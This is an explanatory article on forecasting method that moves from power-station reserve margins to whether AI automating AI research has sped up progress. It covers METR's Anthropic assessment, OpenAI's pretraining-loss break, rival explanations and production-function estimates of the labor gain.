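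American power stations in 1982, for example, had a reserve margin of about 33 percent. If utilities needed a margin of 20 percent to cover breakdowns and hot days, S was 1.33/1.20, or 1.108. The table shows how many years this surplus would have lasted.

| Growth in peak demand | No new capacity | Capacity grows 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3 | no limit |
| 2.6% | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 4% | 2.6 | 4.2 |
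| 7.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

OTA considered any growth rate between 1 and 4 percent plausible, so the surplus could have lasted less than three years or more than ten. The forecaster should compare these times with how long it takes to add capacity. If a power station takes eight years to build and the surplus will last four, a station started now will open four years too late. Sales actually grew 2.8 percent a year over the next decade, and stations already under construction prevented a general shortage.

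The same calculation explains the orders of the early 1970s. With a reserve margin of 21 percent in 1973 and demand growing 7.1 percent a year, the surplus would have lasted about six weeks without new stations. Utilities were right that they had to keep building if the old trend continued, but they wrongly treated g as fixed when their own rising costs were about to reduce it.

Some inputs have a hard upper limit, which makes the calculation easier. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr observed that the share of American energy used to generate electricity was growing 2.6 percent a year, and his trend line reached 50 percent in 2000. At that rate the share would reach 100 percent in 2027, so the trend had to end by then. The actual share in 2000 was 33 percent.

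Growth also uses up customers' unmet wants, so they belong on the list too. Households in California's Sacramento valley began buying air conditioners in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly all of them had one. The California Energy Commission concluded that this source of growth was almost exhausted and correctly forecast slower growth in electricity use. The forecast could have been wrong if people had moved to much larger houses or kept their homes cooler.

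## Forecasting AI progress as AI takes over research work

AI companies improve their models with computing power (compute), data, and the work of people who invent and test better training methods. Skilled researchers are scarce, and this shortage has helped limit progress. Models now do part of the research at the companies that build them. If better models speed up research and faster research leads to better models, the shortage could keep easing. Cheap gas had no similar effect, because it did not help anyone drill better wells. Automating AI research could also bring a one-time gain, after which compute for experiments or a lack of good ideas would limit progress.

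In November 2026 two records suggested that progress had already sped up, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They measure different things.

### Capability indices and pretraining loss

Most benchmarks, or sets of test problems, are useful for only a few years before models solve nearly all of them. A capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale. Researchers estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question, using a formula such as

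chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula to combine mathematics benchmarks. With a at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model one unit better is right 73 percent of the time. The research group also publishes the best-known general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Such a scale has no natural unit. A different assumption about the spread of difficulty stretches some parts of it more than others, so a trend can look straight on one version and curved on another.

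Pretraining loss avoids benchmarks altogether. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for solving problems and following instructions. Loss measures only the result of pretraining:

loss = average of −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which companies also report.

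Loss and index scores can diverge widely. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but index scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

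The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table shows its growth rate since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier rate, using figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | Growth relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
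| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment allows for this, since neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised its team.

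METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The public models' scores alone could also fit a level shift, meaning a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. There could still have been both a jump and faster progress afterward. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. METR's own line rises about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15.

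METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. Under the main estimate, the index would then have grown about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the work, and its findings were less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an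 indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Still, the assessment team was not unanimous about the doubling, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share of it.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to these data, leaving out an internal model, and put the breakpoint in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability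 the models gave the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent after it.

The steeper line covers only about nine months and a few models. Its starting date also came from fitting the data, so the change in slope needs a stricter test than if the date had been named in advance.

The earlier line poorly describes what happened before the break. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5. Apart from GPT-4.5, the record looks like a long plateau followed by a rapid fall.

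Part of the plateau may be an artefact. GPT-4o introduced a new way of dividing text into tokens. If its tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which would raise the loss per token and hide some real progress. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the old slope is too low and the ratio of 7.1 is too high. But the change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

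Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows it next to OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. The loss levels are hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so the useful comparison is between each company's early and late slopes.

Neither the ECI nor the MCI, an index METR calculates, shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of December 5, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and a model that predicts text better may not make equally good use of those steps. METR presents this as a hypothesis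 and says the note has had less review than its usual research. Even if the hypothesis is right, forecasters could draw opposite conclusions from it. The indices might speed up once companies learn to train the new base models to reason well, or a given fall in loss might improve capabilities less than it did before.

### What the breaks of 2024 taught forecasters

AI trends had already changed pace once. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

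If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months after that model's release in February 2025, it would have reached a little under three hours by February 2026. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. METR had changed some of the test's tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a fourfold gap is too large to ignore. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At the new pace, the forecast would have been about eight hours.

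The size and date of the break depended on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train heavily with reinforcement learning.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and forecasting later scores. For three of four measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and older models. The reasoning models started with a jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate was uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.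 However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

A forecaster who noticed the new training method had reason to fit a new line before the scores alone could conclusively show a break in the trend. They also had reason not to expect a break in fields where answers are hard to check automatically. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

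### Rival explanations of the 2026 acceleration

Nobody credited the 2024 break to AI doing research, because the models were not good enough. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist uses this fact in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* to challenge METR's account of Anthropic. The 2024 break appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's growth rate then doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had. If reasoning models had first doubled the pace of the whole field and AI research labor had doubled it again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace has doubled only once. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

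A trend for the whole industry can also steepen when a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

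Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing of the break in Anthropic's trend better than AI labor does, and METR agrees that factors other than AI labor probably played a large role at first. It is less clear why growth was still fast a year later. METR thinks AI labor became the main cause, but its reasons are redacted.

The fast fall in OpenAI's loss needs a separate explanation, because loss excludes reinforcement learning. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the fall is mainly a recovery after OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this view, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use compute that it had not been able to exploit.

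The fall is roughly as large as gw's explanation implies. Loss fell by roughly 0.09 in the four years before the break. If all of that progress happened in the two years without trouble, the normal rate was 0.044 a year. Recovering two lost years would then lower the loss by 0.088, and nine months of normal progress would lower it by another 0.033. The total is 0.121, while the fitted line falls by 0.117 between February and November. The match depends on the generous assumption that nothing improved during the other two years, but it makes gw's explanation hard to dismiss.

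Compute is part of gw's explanation for OpenAI. For Anthropic, METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A jump from one unusually large model could still raise the trend temporarily, and extra compute for experiments could speed up research without any help from AI.

The next table applies each explanation to the coming year.

| Explanation | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's loss |
|---|---|---|
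| AI research labor, with growing effect | Rises more than 29 points | Falls by more than 0.156 |
| Late gain from reinforcement learning | Rises about 29 points, or fewer as the gain runs out | No clear prediction |
| Recovery of pretraining | No clear prediction | Falls by roughly 0.04 |
| More compute | Speeds up or slows with compute | Speeds up or slows with compute |
| Artefacts of measurement | Break shrinks with new tests | Break shrinks with a larger sample |

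A year of data should be enough to distinguish growth of 29 points a year from the old rate of 15. Epoch AI's index gave Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, a score of 154 with a range from 152 to 158. Errors of that size are too small to obscure a 14-point gap, but they could easily obscure the difference between steady growth and a mild further acceleration. OpenAI's next few models will be a better test of gw's explanation, because the two forecasts for loss differ almost fourfold. The internal model that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out of their fit already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

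### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI research labor did cause the doubling, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gain at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Suppose better methods normally supply two thirds of progress and training compute supplies the rest. To double total progress from 3 units a year to 6 while compute still supplies 1, methods must supply 5 units instead of 2, so they must improve 2.5 times as fast. If methods and compute normally contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast. Both figures assume that index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute grew no faster than before. Cotra then widens the range to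 between two and three, because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes Cobb-Douglas production with equal weights on the two, so research output rises with the square root of labor. Speeding up research two- to threefold by adding only labor therefore takes four to nine times as much of it.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so AI's help must keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose each year of normal progress makes the next improvement 1.4 times as hard. After six months at 2.5 times the normal speed, researchers have made 15 months of progress, nine more than usual. The next improvement is then 1.29 times as hard as it would otherwise have been. The labor gain must rise from 6.3 to about 10, which matches Cotra's estimate.

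The table varies these assumptions. Methods supply two thirds of normal progress except in the second row.

| Assumptions | Labor gain at first | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubled by AI, equal weights | 6.3 | 10 |
| Same, but methods supply half of normal progress | 9 | 18 |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast, 80 percent of the increase from AI | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Progress 1.4 times as fast, 80 percent of the increase from AI | 2.2 | 2.6 |
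| Progress doubled, labor has a weight of 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Progress doubled, labor has a weight of 0.3 | 21 | 49 |

The answer therefore ranges from under three to almost fifty, and METR's data do not determine the weight of labor. A different production function could rule out Cotra's explanation. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labor can only double research output, which is not enough to make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. Either labor substitutes for experiments more easily than this elasticity implies, or something besides labor contributed.

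By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain also requires AI to speed up at least nine tenths of researchers' original work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers can partly avoid the limit from Amdahl's law by choosing different work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas.

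Direct measurements of the gain are poor. Anthropic's staff put it at twelvefold on average in informal emoji polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. A controlled trial would be better. In one that METR ran in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent. METR started another that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second trial's data became unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the gain.

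### Whether the acceleration will compound

If AI's help doubles the rate of progress, that rate can fall again even if the help is permanent, as it does after any one-time gain in research input. In the first row of the table, if the labor gain stays at tenfold for another year, overall progress slows from twice the old rate to about 1.5 times. The gain would have to reach about 28-fold to keep progress at twice the old rate, and rise above that to speed it up further. These figures assume that compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate and that ideas get harder to find at the illustrative rate above.

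Forecasters who expect compounding think better models will supply that increase. Cotra estimates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz gives a similar timeline for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a possible burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

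METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This is evidence for the compounding view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The extrapolations also depend on the last parts of research being as easy to automate as the first. In sequencing, one stage became almost free, but laboratories then had to wait for sample preparation and analysis. Similarly, an AI researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run.

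Other forecasts leave more room for such limits. According to METR's *Notes*, in February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model that predicts AI research will be 99 percent automated in about 2032. That forecast predates most of the evidence in this dispute, and in July Kwa argued that the eightfold rise in merged code implied a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow much faster than the rest. Even so, its median forecast put artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most intellectual work, about three years away.

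Recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a large acceleration either. If the figure for all developers is the right one, Greenblatt was nearly correct, because 80 percent of an increase of 0.4 is 0.32, just above the 0.3 at the top of his range.

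A deliberate limit could also become the binding constraint. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a rule would make loss a less reliable guide to progress, because companies would have a reason to seek improvements from reinforcement learning instead.
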